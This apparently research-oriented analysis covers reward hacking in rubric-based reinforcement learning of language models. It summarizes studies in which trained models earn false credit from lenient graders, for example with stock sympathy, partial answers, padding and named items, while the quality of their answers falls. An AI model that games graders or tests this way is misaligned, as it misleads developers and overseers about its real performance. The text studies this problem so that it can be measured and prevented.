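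Studies of how well models grade empathy have mixed results. Kumar and colleagues found that language models were generally reliable on the same aspects of empathic communication as experts, and much more reliable than crowdworkers. This suggests that graders' errors on value criteria occur partly where competent people also disagree. However, *EmplifAI* (2026), a dataset of Japanese medical conversations, describes replies from a strong OpenAI model that Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 5 out of 5 but people rated very differently. Asked to explain its ratings, Gemini cited formality, accurate information and suitable advice. The researchers chose the largest disagreements for this analysis, so it can't show how common the problem is. On replies from LLM-jp, a Japanese model, Gemini's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with people's for general empathy and 0.53 for fluency.

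Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians' agreement on HealthBench also varies by theme, from 0.57 to 0.73 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement on both "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1, the original grader, scored 0.709 against the physicians overall. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, for criteria about asking the user for missing context.

Physicians seem to disagree more because of missing information than because of medical uncertainty. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information that could have settled the matter, compared with 13.4% where medicine had no clear answer and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. If rubric writers attach value criteria mostly to vague, emotional messages and factual criteria to complete clinical questions, the messages will make the value criteria look harder to judge.

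Estimating the difference in leniency directly would require one grader to judge both kinds of criteria, with generous and strict errors counted separately. *RubricEval* (2026) contains some of the necessary data, with 3,486 criterion-level judgments sorted into content, form, quality and style. Its reference labels come from an automated procedure that agreed with people in 85% of a sample of 160, so any estimate that used them would also have to correct for errors in the labels.

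### Why subtraction removes only a constant bias

Subtracting the untrained model's gaming rate accounts for the training grader's initial leniency, but it works only if the reference judges' errors stay the same. Suppose the true number of false credits on 1,000 value criteria doubles from 100 to 200 during training.

| Reference judges' errors | Measured before | Measured after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
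| None | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Wrongly reject 30 deserved credits each time | 130 | 230 | 100 |
| Catch 70% of false credits each time | 70 | 140 | 70 |
| Catch 70% before training and 35% after | 70 | 70 | 0 |

If the number of wrong rejections stays constant, it doesn't affect the measured increase. If the judges miss a constant share of failures, the measured increase is smaller but still visible. But if the judges catch half as large a share of false credits while the number of false credits doubles, the measured increase disappears.

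Rubric training could easily make reference judges too lenient, because it makes replies more polished and more similar to whatever graders reward. Gemini's generous ratings of fluent, correct but unempathetic replies show how this might happen. Reference judges can also be too strict. Those who dislike formulaic writing might start rejecting credit that graders were right to give, which would look like an increase in gaming.

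*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the same problem in comparisons between two models. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by Youden's *J*, which is *s* + *d* − 1. It is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect judge. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its *J* was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Using one set of error rates for both models assumes that these values are equal. In one comparison, this assumption made the better model appear worse, with apparently high confidence.

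A model before and after training is in effect two models. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect answers stay the same, but training can change those error rates.

Fiedler also shows that a mismatch in error rates distorts a corrected comparison in proportion to 1/*J*. In the first example, *J* is 0.55 for value criteria and 0.90 for factual criteria, so the same mismatch would distort the value side about 1.6 times as much, and comparing the two kinds of criteria wouldn't cancel out the distortion. Researchers would have to measure the judges' error rates again on replies from the trained model, separately for each kind of criterion.

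### When leniency is part of the effect

Researchers might try to make the comparison fairer by adjusting for leniency, either by calculation or by choosing value and factual criteria on which the grader is equally lenient. Whether they should depends on where the leniency comes from.

If the grader's instructions require exact doses but give the model the benefit of the doubt on tone, the extra leniency on "shows empathy" comes from the instructions. Researchers should remove this confound, which differs between the groups of criteria and affects the gaming rate but is unrelated to whether value words are hard to break into checks.

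A grader might accept stock sympathy even when the instructions are the same for every criterion. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes how a model can settle on one interpretation of a word that has several legitimate ones, without the discussion people would normally have about it. Supporters of special resistance can argue that the value word causes the grader's errors in this way. If so, leniency is a mechanism linking the value word to the effect that researchers set out to measure, and adjusting for leniency would remove that effect.

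A study of smoking would make this mistake if it compared smokers only with non-smokers whose lungs were equally damaged. It might find little difference in their health, because lung damage is one of the ways smoking harms people.

Matching criteria by leniency can do the same. If researchers keep only the value criteria on which the grader rejects 95% of failures, they will probably keep "does not blame the patient" and drop "shows empathy". The gap may then disappear because matching removed the criteria that are hardest to grade strictly. Finding no gap after matching is therefore only weak evidence that models game both kinds of criteria equally often, though a gap that remains is still informative.

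Changing the grader's instructions is more informative than adjusting the numbers. Suppose the grader accepts 40% of responses that fail a value criterion and 5% of those that fail a factual one, and that clearer instructions reduce the first figure to 20% without affecting the second. The original instructions then accounted for 20 points of the 35-point gap. The other 15 might come from the value word, vagueness or the grader's limited ability. If the grader also accepts 20% of responses that fail "gives a fairly detailed history", which is vague but not evaluative, vagueness is the more likely explanation.

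The content of the new instructions also matters. For example, "Give no credit for sympathy that would fit any message" is a descriptive check. If adding it makes the grader much more accurate, the check has replaced part of the value word, which counts against the idea that value words especially resist such replacement. If written checks fail but a set of rated examples succeeds, the result would fit McDowell's view better, although the examples might still teach a descriptive pattern that nobody has managed to write down.

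Researchers can report the gap with and without adjusting for the grader's initial leniency. A developer deciding how far to trust a score needs the unadjusted gap, because false credit is misleading whatever its cause. The adjusted gap helps researchers judge whether value words increase gaming in some way other than through that leniency.

### Checking the judges

Replacing model judges with expert panels doesn't remove the uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench verdicts. Excluding the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians reduced disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation came from particular combinations of physician, criterion and reply, or from chance. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how often physicians would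 contradict themselves.

Using more experts per criterion would help if their disagreement is random, but not if they share a bias. For example, medical examiners who give marks for "I'm sorry to hear that" might accept the same phrase from a model. To avoid adding biases, the experts shouldn't know whether a reply comes from before or after training, or what the training grader decided.

Experts are expensive, so one option is to combine a few of their verdicts with many corrected model verdicts. Lee and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. None of the seven model judges they compared was accurate enough to make the combined estimate more precise than one from the same human verdicts alone. Results were better on an easier benchmark. For a few hundred value criteria, it may therefore make more sense to have experts judge the criteria directly.

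If model judges are necessary, the rule for combining their verdicts should guard against the error they are likely to make. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) finds that model judges are good at recognizing correct answers but poor at rejecting incorrect ones, and that ordinary voting doesn't solve this. Letting a minority of judges veto an answer helps to a limited extent. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, requiring all four models to approve a response, rather than at least two, cut wrongly lenient verdicts from 16 to about eight. Under this rule, one model's disapproval is enough to reject a response, so more responses are wrongly rejected.

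Planted answers are a more direct check. Researchers write some replies that meet a criterion and others that fail it, mix them with the model's replies, and count the judges' mistakes. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses 210 short answers written so that each of ten checklist items is either present or absent. The correct verdicts are set in advance, so researchers can measure how often a judge wrongly accepts or rejects an answer without relying on another judge's opinion.

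For the feverish child, planted replies could state 240 mg, state 400 mg, or tell the mother to follow the package. Others could respond to her fear about her older son's seizure or offer only stock sympathy. The correct dose doesn't depend on the writer's judgment, but whether a reply is empathetic or hollow does. Several people should agree on how to classify each empathetic or hollow reply before it enters the set, though this leaves out the borderline cases that judges find hardest.

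The planted failures must also be equally subtle across the types of criteria. If the wrong doses are obvious and the hollow sympathy is skillful, the judges will look worse on value criteria because of how the researchers wrote the test. Researchers also can't use clumsy replies written before training to learn how judges handle the polished ones that appear later, so a full protocol would add new planted answers as training goes on.

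Human-rated examples can help a judge apply a rubric as people do. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, the only methods that improved agreement with people on all four health rubrics (clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness) used such examples, in training or in the prompt. The best version reached a correlation of only 0.184 with human ratings, so most of the disagreement remained, and the researchers tested these methods on only one model. Rescaling the judge's scores to match people's didn't produce the same improvement, which suggests that the judge wasn't only too generous or too strict overall. Examples also reflect their raters' opinions, so giving the same ones to the reference judges and the training grader may make their errors more alike.

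If the reference judges still disagree, researchers can publish the disagreement instead of reducing it to a single verdict. In the earlier example with 300 false credits of each kind, the three judges would split as follows.

| Judges who reject the credit | Value criteria | Factual criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 518 | 510 |
| One | 227 | 172 |
| Two | 151 | 60 |
| Three | 104 | 258 |

From the last row alone, factual criteria seem to be gamed far more often than value criteria. But the row above it shows that the judges often split two to one on value criteria, so requiring a unanimous verdict probably misses many false credits there. Most of the credits with a single rejection are deserved, and one judge rejected them by mistake. If people supplied the verdicts, a sample of their reasons would also help separate mistakes from differences of opinion. A judge who overlooked the older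 son's seizure has made a mistake, while one who thinks a frightened parent needs the dose before any sympathy has a different view of what empathy requires.

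## Cost, weight and other differences between the kinds of criteria

Even if the reference judges never made a mistake, models could game value criteria and other criteria at different rates for reasons unrelated to value words. Faking empathy may be easier than faking a dose, or the rubric may give the dose more points. Criteria also differ in how much room they leave for improvement, how often their wording recurs, how many demands they contain, and whether they reward content or penalize errors.

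### The effort of meeting a criterion and of faking it

A weighted sum counts credit the same however the policy earns it, so training favors whichever way is easier. "I'm so sorry to hear that" takes six words, while real empathy with the mother has to draw on what she wrote. An evasive sentence about the package instructions is equally easy to write, but the difficulty of stating the dose depends on the model. A model that has learned the usual dose per kilogram can write "240 mg", which is shorter than the evasion, while a smaller model that hasn't learned it can earn the credit only by evading or guessing.

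Differences in how hard the criteria are to meet can therefore shift the comparison in either direction. A small model may be unable to give correct doses, which raises its gaming rate on factual criteria and can hide a gap between that rate and the rate on value criteria. A larger model can get facts right more easily, so a gap may appear if real empathy hasn't become easier to the same degree.

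Before training, researchers can estimate how hard a criterion is to meet and how hard it is to fake. To estimate the first, they can put the criterion in the untrained model's prompt and have reference judges count how often the replies truly meet it. To estimate the second, they can ask the model for replies that seem to meet the criterion but don't, and count how often the training grader accepts them. Comparisons are fairer between value and factual criteria with similar results on both tests. However, the second test partly measures the grader's leniency, so matching on it may remove the value criteria that are hardest to grade.

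### What a weighted sum taught a medical model

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines how cost affects training when each criterion is rewarded separately. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics for 300 steps, with 8 responses to each prompt and Doubao-mini as the training grader. They then measured rubric coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Rubric coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both. Its agreement with physicians on the consensus criteria was 0.62, slightly below the average physician's 0.65.

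Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. The researchers repeated the training with more checkpoints and found that most of the drop in appropriateness came early, from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

False credit seems to have increased too. The share of the physicians' positive criteria that a model from the training grader's family accepted but DeepSeek rejected rose from 27.5% before training to 44% to 46% after. This share is a version of *F/T* on criteria that the policy never trained on, but the researchers didn't report it separately for value and factual criteria.

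They also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and graded the edited versions to see what the reward encouraged. The table shows the average change in reward, on a scale of 0 to 100. "Grouped" means the same criteria earn points only when every criterion in their group is met.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
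| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could lose its most important advice, gain one named item and still score much higher. The researchers describe the incentive as equal reward for unequal effort. If two criteria have the same weight, a reminder to drink fluids earns as much as a correct decision about emergency care, but only the decision requires clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong.

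*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) identifies the same problem, that points for extra criteria can make up for failed essential ones. To prevent this, it sets the whole reward to zero when a response clearly fails any essential criterion.

Grouping works more gradually. In the fever rubric, "shows empathy" is worth 5 points and the dose 8. Suppose the two form one group worth 13 points, awarded only if both criteria are met. If the model gets the dose right 10% of the time, adding a sympathetic phrase that the grader accepts raises the expected total by 1.3 points instead of 5. If it gets the dose right 90% of the time, the phrase adds 11.7 points. Grouping therefore weakens the incentive to fake empathy in otherwise bad answers but strengthens it in nearly complete ones.

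When the researchers trained the model with the criteria grouped but otherwise unchanged, appropriateness reached 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. It reached 36.7 when the grader read the whole checklist and gave one overall score. The researchers' own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves and what would make it fail. With ProRubric, appropriateness reached 36.8 and coverage was 35.0.

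They also tested other explanations. Lowering the maximum response length made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the untrained model restored appropriateness to 49.3 at the strongest setting, but coverage then rose by less than two points, so the policy had learned little. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers from the same rubric dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3, which suggests that the prompts and rubrics cause the damage only when used as a reward.

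### Why writing improved and medicine didn't

The researchers repeated the training in three other domains. To compare them, they used four general criteria for appropriateness: whether the answer deals with the main request first, adapts to the user's situation, leaves out useless or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. They also had two judges compare pairs of answers without a rubric. The last two columns give the share of decided pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model.

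| Domain | Change in appropriateness | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | +7.3 | +22.7 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −0.8 | +10.8 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | +2.4 | +17.9 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +1.3 | +18.9 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In medicine, the policy could gain points both by naming items and by adding relevant material that nobody had asked for. Science criteria often required a derivation, such as calculating a threshold energy, and in 195 of 300 cases naming an item didn't change the reward. But adding relevant material still raised the reward, so science answers also became less focused.

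This doesn't explain the results for writing, where extra substance was rewarded almost as much as in medicine and the answers improved. The researchers suggest that writing policies may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but they don't settle the question. They also can't separate the effect of the domain from that of its rubrics' structure, because science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, while rubrics in the other domains had 27 to 32 positively weighted criteria.

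Two judges can agree that an answer is longer and more complete but disagree about whether it is better, as seems to have happened with science. DeepSeek preferred the trained model's longer answers, but when it judged redundancy separately, it passed at most 1% of the trained answers that it preferred, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. It seems to have treated the added completeness as worth the extra length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not.

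### Does the study favor either explanation?

Supporters of the generic Goodhart reading can point out that the damage changed with how the reward combined the criteria, while the wording of the criteria stayed the same. If value words were the whole problem, regrouping the criteria shouldn't have helped. The losses in science also fit this reading, because many of the science criteria concern verifiable derivations. Answers in writing improved, even though value words might seem to matter most there.

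Someone who thinks value criteria are especially hard to game could reply that "appropriateness" is a value judgment. For example, one of the physicians' criteria for "My baby has a fever" is that the answer should convey enough urgency without being "overly alarmist". Many of the medical training criteria were descriptive checks, such as whether an answer mentions whiplash as a common injury after a collision. The trained model passed more of these checks while its answers became less appropriate, just as the cold reply to the mother passed four checks for empathy. Even with ProRubric, the trained model scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model.

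The reply is good, because the main result concerns whether meeting descriptive checks amounts to having a quality, and a gaming rate for individual criteria doesn't measure that. But checklists can also leave out things that are easy to describe. The trained model often put its advice late in the response, and in one example it first mentioned calling 911 after more than 2,000 characters. That response would have failed the HealthBench criterion that asks for emergency advice within the first one or two sentences. So some of the lost appropriateness may come from missing checks that somebody could have written.

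Another experiment in the same study comes closer to testing a value criterion. The researchers added to every medical checklist a criterion that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the ordinary weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 without reducing coverage. Training on an evaluative criterion thus improved a separate evaluative measure. This is only weak evidence against the view that models mainly game such criteria, because the new criterion is almost the same as the physicians' criteria and most of the loss in appropriateness remained.

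The training grader was also harsh on this criterion. It marked the criterion unmet in 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. In a sample of those verdicts, DeepSeek rated 52.0% as unwarranted.

### Weight and room for improvement

The added criterion also had a large weight. The researchers set its weight to the rubric's total weight divided by the number of ProRubric groups, which ranged from two to five, so it made up between a sixth and a third of the new total. That is far more than a typical criterion in a list of about 30. This weight alone might make a value criterion change behavior more than a factual one.

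Giving a criterion more weight increases the incentive both to meet it and to fake meeting it. If value criteria have low weights, the policy gains less reward by gaming them, which can hide a gap between them and factual or format criteria. Equal weights may not give the criteria equal influence, because only differences between responses to the same prompt matter in training. A criterion that all the responses pass, or all fail, has no influence whatever its weight.

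For a criterion with weight *w* that a share *p* of the responses pass, one measure of influence is how much it spreads out their points:

$$w\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Suppose a rubric gives 8 points for the dose and 5 for empathy, and 1 of 16 responses gets credit for the dose while 8 of 16 get credit for empathy. The standard deviation is 8 × 0.24, or about 1.9 points, for the dose and 5 × 0.5, or 2.5 points, for empathy. The empathy criterion has more influence although the rubric gives it less weight.

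Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often criteria fail to distinguish between responses in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*. They sampled groups of responses from two untrained models to 1,300 prompts, some from HealthBench and some from their own set of questions about images. For 17% to 26% of the criteria, every response in the group passed, and for another 20% to 33%, none did. Together, these criteria received 45% to 51% of the "training pressure", the researchers' term for a criterion's share of the weight in its category. The weights people had assigned to the criteria were almost uncorrelated with how much the responses differed on them, and about half of the highest-weight criteria didn't distinguish between responses.

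These two groups of criteria affect the comparison differently. If every response already gets credit for stock sympathy, subtracting the untrained model's rate removes that gaming from the comparison. If no response gets credit on the dose criterion, whether honestly or by evasion, training has nothing to reinforce. Factual criteria then seem hard to game, which widens the gap between them and value criteria.

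In Tyagi and colleagues' image dataset, style criteria had the lowest average weight, 2.30 out of 5, and made up only 2.8% of the total. The untrained model already passed most of them. These facts would tend to reduce newly learned gaming on style, but the style category doesn't correspond to value criteria, since it includes requirements for an alphabetized bullet list as well as for language suited to a high school student. The grader's prompt also labels each criterion "objective" or "subjective", which could make the grader treat the two kinds differently.

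Their method, POW3R, gives each category in a rubric the same total weight, then moves weight within the category toward criteria on which the current responses differ. In a rubric with nine factual criteria and one style criterion of equal weight, the first step raises the style criterion's share from 10% to 50%. The second step multiplies each weight by a factor between 0.67 and 1.5, then rescales the weights to restore the category's total. In their experiments, POW3R took 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps than ordinary rubric training to reach the same scores. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 28.0 before training, 29.6 after training on the ordinary weighted sum and 32.7 with POW3R.

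These are rubric scores, so they don't show how much of the improvement was false credit. If responses differ on a criterion mainly because some contain a phrase that fools the grader, POW3R will give that criterion more weight. The researchers acknowledge that a consistent grading bias would affect which criteria the method emphasizes in training. Yang and colleagues, using a stronger judge from another model family, found that this reweighting did worse than the ordinary weighted sum.

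Other methods also change the relative weights of criteria during training. *Focal Reward* (2026) scales each weight by how far responses still fall short on that criterion, while *MetaRubric* (2026) adjusts the weights of groups of criteria in response to the policy's errors. A comparison that uses any of these methods should record the weights at each checkpoint, because they may differ from those in the initial rubric.

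A simple way to match criteria is to keep only those that the untrained model passes, say, 25% to 75% of the time, then pair value and factual criteria with similar pass rates and give them equal weight. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) adapts a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult an item is and how well it separates strong from weak answers. Researchers could use this method to match criteria on both.

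Value and factual criteria that start with similar pass rates may not keep them during training. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes training in which the rubric changes along with the policy. When all the responses in a group received the same reward, it was almost always because they already met every criterion. Responses may all start to meet the value criteria sooner than the factual ones, so researchers need to check pass rates throughout training. They could also train a second model with the weights of the value and factual criteria swapped. If the difference in gaming shrinks or reverses, weight explains at least part of it.

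### Wording repeated across prompts

A rubric writer can attach "shows empathy" to thousands of prompts, but "states 240 mg" fits very few. Yang and colleagues note that a shortcut for a repeated criterion, such as opening with a tidy summary to satisfy "well-organized", earns reward on every prompt with that criterion. A policy therefore gets far more practice at faking empathy than at evading any one dosage question. This tends to make the gaming rate higher on value criteria, even if the value word itself makes no difference.

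Repeating a criterion within a rubric has a similar effect. If "shows empathy" and "responds with compassion" both appear, one sympathetic phrase can earn credit for both. Yang and colleagues randomly drop criteria during training to make shortcuts less reliable, and they show why near-duplicates weaken this remedy. If each of *r* copies has an independent probability *f* of being dropped, all of them are dropped together with probability *f*<sup>*r*</sup>. With two copies and a probability of one half, both empathy criteria are dropped only a quarter of the time. Treating the copies as one block restores this to one half.

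Near-duplicates are easy to remove, but matching repetition across prompts is harder. Adding "gives the emergency number" to every rubric would make a factual criterion repeat, but the policy could learn the number, so the repetition would teach it to comply honestly. "States the correct maximum daily dose for this patient" is a better match because, like "shows empathy", it keeps the same wording but requires a different answer for each patient. Rewording the empathy criterion for each prompt wouldn't be enough, because the same stock phrase could still earn credit under every version.

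### Several demands in one criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders often credit a compound criterion when a response meets only part of it. For example, suppose a criterion asks for a dose, a frequency and a maximum duration, and the model gets each right 80% of the time, independently. All three are right in 51% of replies. If the grader gives credit whenever at least two are right, it credits 90% of replies, and 43% of those credits are false. If the criterion asked for only one item and the grader made no errors, the same model would have a gaming rate of zero.

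Factual criteria combine demands more often, which can hide a gap between the kinds of criteria. Splitting them solves the grading problem but brings back the incentive in the ProRubric study, because each part now earns credit separately. Grouping criteria brings back the grading problem, because a grader that overlooks a missing part could give the whole group credit. The simplest solution for the comparison is to choose factual criteria that make only one demand, such as the dose alone. Where that isn't possible, reference judges can record which part is missing, so that researchers can recalculate the rates without those cases.

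### Rewarding content and penalizing errors

A model can raise its score on criteria such as "shows empathy" or "states the dose" by adding text, but each claim it adds is another chance to fail "contains no medically incorrect statements". Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria that reward content carried 90.2% of the weight in their training rubrics and 76.1% in HealthBench.

Comparing "shows empathy" with the blanket accuracy criterion would therefore mix two kinds of incentive. If other criteria reward longer answers, the policy will make more claims, and the grader will miss some of the additional errors. False credit for accuracy then rises, even though the policy gained nothing on that criterion from making those errors. This can make factual criteria look more gamed than value criteria. The opposite can happen if the policy learns to avoid mistakes by saying very little.

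The wording of a penalty also changes the effect of a grader's bias. To train on HealthBench's negative criteria, Tyagi and colleagues reversed them so that the grader judges whether a response avoids the fault. Suppose a grader wrongly answers "yes" 10% of the time and wrongly answers "no" 2% of the time. A reply that blames the patient escapes the penalty 2% of the time if the criterion is "blames the patient", but gets false credit 10% of the time if the criterion is "avoids blaming the patient".

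It makes sense to pair each value criterion with a factual or format criterion worded in the same direction, so that both require something or both forbid something. "Shows empathy" can be paired with "states 240 mg", and "does not blame the patient" with "does not recommend aspirin". For the second pair, researchers also need prompts that make failure more likely. Few replies will blame a mother for her child's fever, but more might blame a patient who stopped taking a prescribed drug.

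## What experiments on rubric-trained models show

The published experiments closest to the proposed measurement are by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. Both groups trained small language models on medical and science rubrics, then used stronger models to check the credit the training grader had given. They found a great deal of false credit, and a large share of it almost certainly went to criteria about factual content. But neither group reports false credit by type of criterion, so their results don't show whether models game value criteria more often than other criteria.

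### Weak and strong training graders

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, four times. Two runs used about 12,500 medical prompts and two used about 19,800 science prompts. The two runs in each subject differed only in their training grader, which was weak (GPT-4o-mini) in one and strong (GPT-OSS-120B) in the other.

The researchers chose the graders by comparing several candidates with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on answers from the untrained model. The strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak grader agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its mistakes gave answers too much credit. It is also much cheaper to run, which is partly why developers still use graders like it.

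During training, the researchers tracked the exploitation rate, the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The panel's score for the medical model with the weak grader rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then leveled off and slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The weak grader's score rose throughout.

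The 39% and 63% come from the first 25 steps, so they mostly reflect how lenient the grader was toward a model that had barely started training. Training then added 26 points in medicine and 12 in science. The science run ended with the higher rate but had the smaller increase, the same kind of reversal as in the earlier invented example.

To test whether model size mattered, Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run, with the same weak grader, on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger models got better scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

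In another of their tests, the panel gave the untrained 7B model's medical answers 0.75 when the model had the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 when it didn't. The trained model never scored as high as 0.75 without the rubric. Estimating a criterion's difficulty by putting it in the prompt, as suggested earlier, would therefore make factual criteria look easier to meet than they are in training, because a criterion like "states 240 mg" gives the model the answer, whereas "shows empathy" only tells it what to do.

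### How far to trust the panel

The exploitation rate depends on the panel's accuracy, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight and has a maximum score of 100.

| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, when a rejection must be unanimous | 80.5 | 80.3 |
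| Strong training grader | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Weak training grader | 76.3 | 74.5 |

The strong training grader and the panel agreed with the experts almost equally well, so there is little reason to side with the panel when the grader and panel disagree. The panel may therefore have wrongly rejected some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that it rejected in the strong-grader runs. The experts judged answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, older models that had not been trained with rubrics.

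Mistakes by the panel are a less likely explanation for the rise with the weak grader, because the panel would have to make more of them as training went on. Two other checks also suggest that the model stopped improving. On HealthBench, scored by GPT-4.1, the medical model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

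The other check doesn't need a judge. The researchers had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely those answers were without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. With the weak graders, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The check measures whole answers, so it can't show which criteria the model was gaming.

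### The graders' mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues also classified all 53,447 false credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations, then wrote a sentence explaining why the training grader was wrong. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three groups. The examples in this table come from the invented case of the feverish child, not from their data.

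| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The reply gives 240 mg but not the limit of four doses |
| Treating something implied as if the reply stated it | 34.6% | "Keep an eye on him" passes as advice to get help if his breathing changes |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "The right dose depends on your child's weight" passes as a dose |

The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training or between subjects. Training seems to have produced more of the same kinds of mistakes.

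All three groups involve criteria that require precise content. The grader overlooks a required part, credits the answer with a statement it never made, or accepts a related claim in place of the right one. A dosage criterion can fail in each of these ways, which is strong evidence that models can game factual criteria even when those criteria contain no value words.

The shares don't show how often the criteria were factual, because GPT-5.4 was told to describe the logical structure of each mistake without its topic. If a grader accepted "I'm so sorry to hear that" as empathy, GPT-5.4 might describe the mistake as accepting a related statement in place of the required one, and the case would be counted with the dosage mistakes in the last row. Most criteria in these rubrics also ask for content, so mistakes about content would be the most common even if the model gamed the few value criteria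 at twice the rate.

### Which criteria the trained model met

Mahmoud and colleagues divide one result by category. For the medical run with the strong grader, they report reference judges' assessments of how much of each category the answers satisfied before and after training. The last column gives the change for the same model on HealthBench, whose rubrics it hadn't trained on.

| Category | Before | After | Change in points | Change on HealthBench |
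|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimers | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 | +10.8 |
| Mentions of a topic | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 | +8.6 |
| Lists of items | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 | +10.7 |
| Specific assertions | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 | +8.6 |
| Style and communication | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 | +1.2 |
| Verified correctness | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 | +4.7 |
| Constraints (things to avoid) | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 | −4.5 |

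This table shows the change in satisfaction for each category, so it doesn't rank the categories by how much the model gamed them. Calculating a gaming rate also requires the training grader's credits, which the researchers don't report by category.

The satisfaction figures in the table are compatible with false credit being more common for style criteria or for specific assertions. Suppose the grader never denied deserved credit. If, after training, it credited 85% of style criteria and 45% of specific assertions, about 30% of the style credits and 25% of the assertion credits would be false. If it credited 65% and 60% instead, the shares would be 8% and 44%.

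The changes are hard to compare even as a measure of learning, because style criteria started much higher and had less room to improve. Of the criteria that the untrained model failed, training fixed a net share of about 16% for specific assertions, 12% for style and communication, and 47% for safety disclaimers. The first two categories are therefore closer than their raw changes of +12.5 and +5.7 suggest.

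Those disclaimers are probably the best example of hollow compliance in the study. The judges accepted that the new answers contained the required advice, so the increase isn't false credit. But when the three panel models rated the answers without seeing the rubric, the average safety score went from 5.76 to 5.61 on a scale of 1 to 7, and it hardly changed on HealthBench either. The advice to see a doctor became much more common, but the judges didn't rate the answers as any safer. The longer answers may also have contained more dangerous claims, which would hide a real benefit from the advice.

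The model similarly satisfied more criteria about specific assertions while its rating for factual correctness fell by 0.85 points. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and made more claims, including more false ones. Completeness was the only quality that improved, by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91. When given the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

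### False credit late in training

Yang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Every 20 steps, they tested each model on prompts it hadn't trained on. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 difficult prompts, and the science test was ResearchQA, which has research questions with rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as the training grader, judged the same answers.

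In medicine, the stronger judge's score for the 8B model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score rose to 72%. The gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29 points to 44. In science, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

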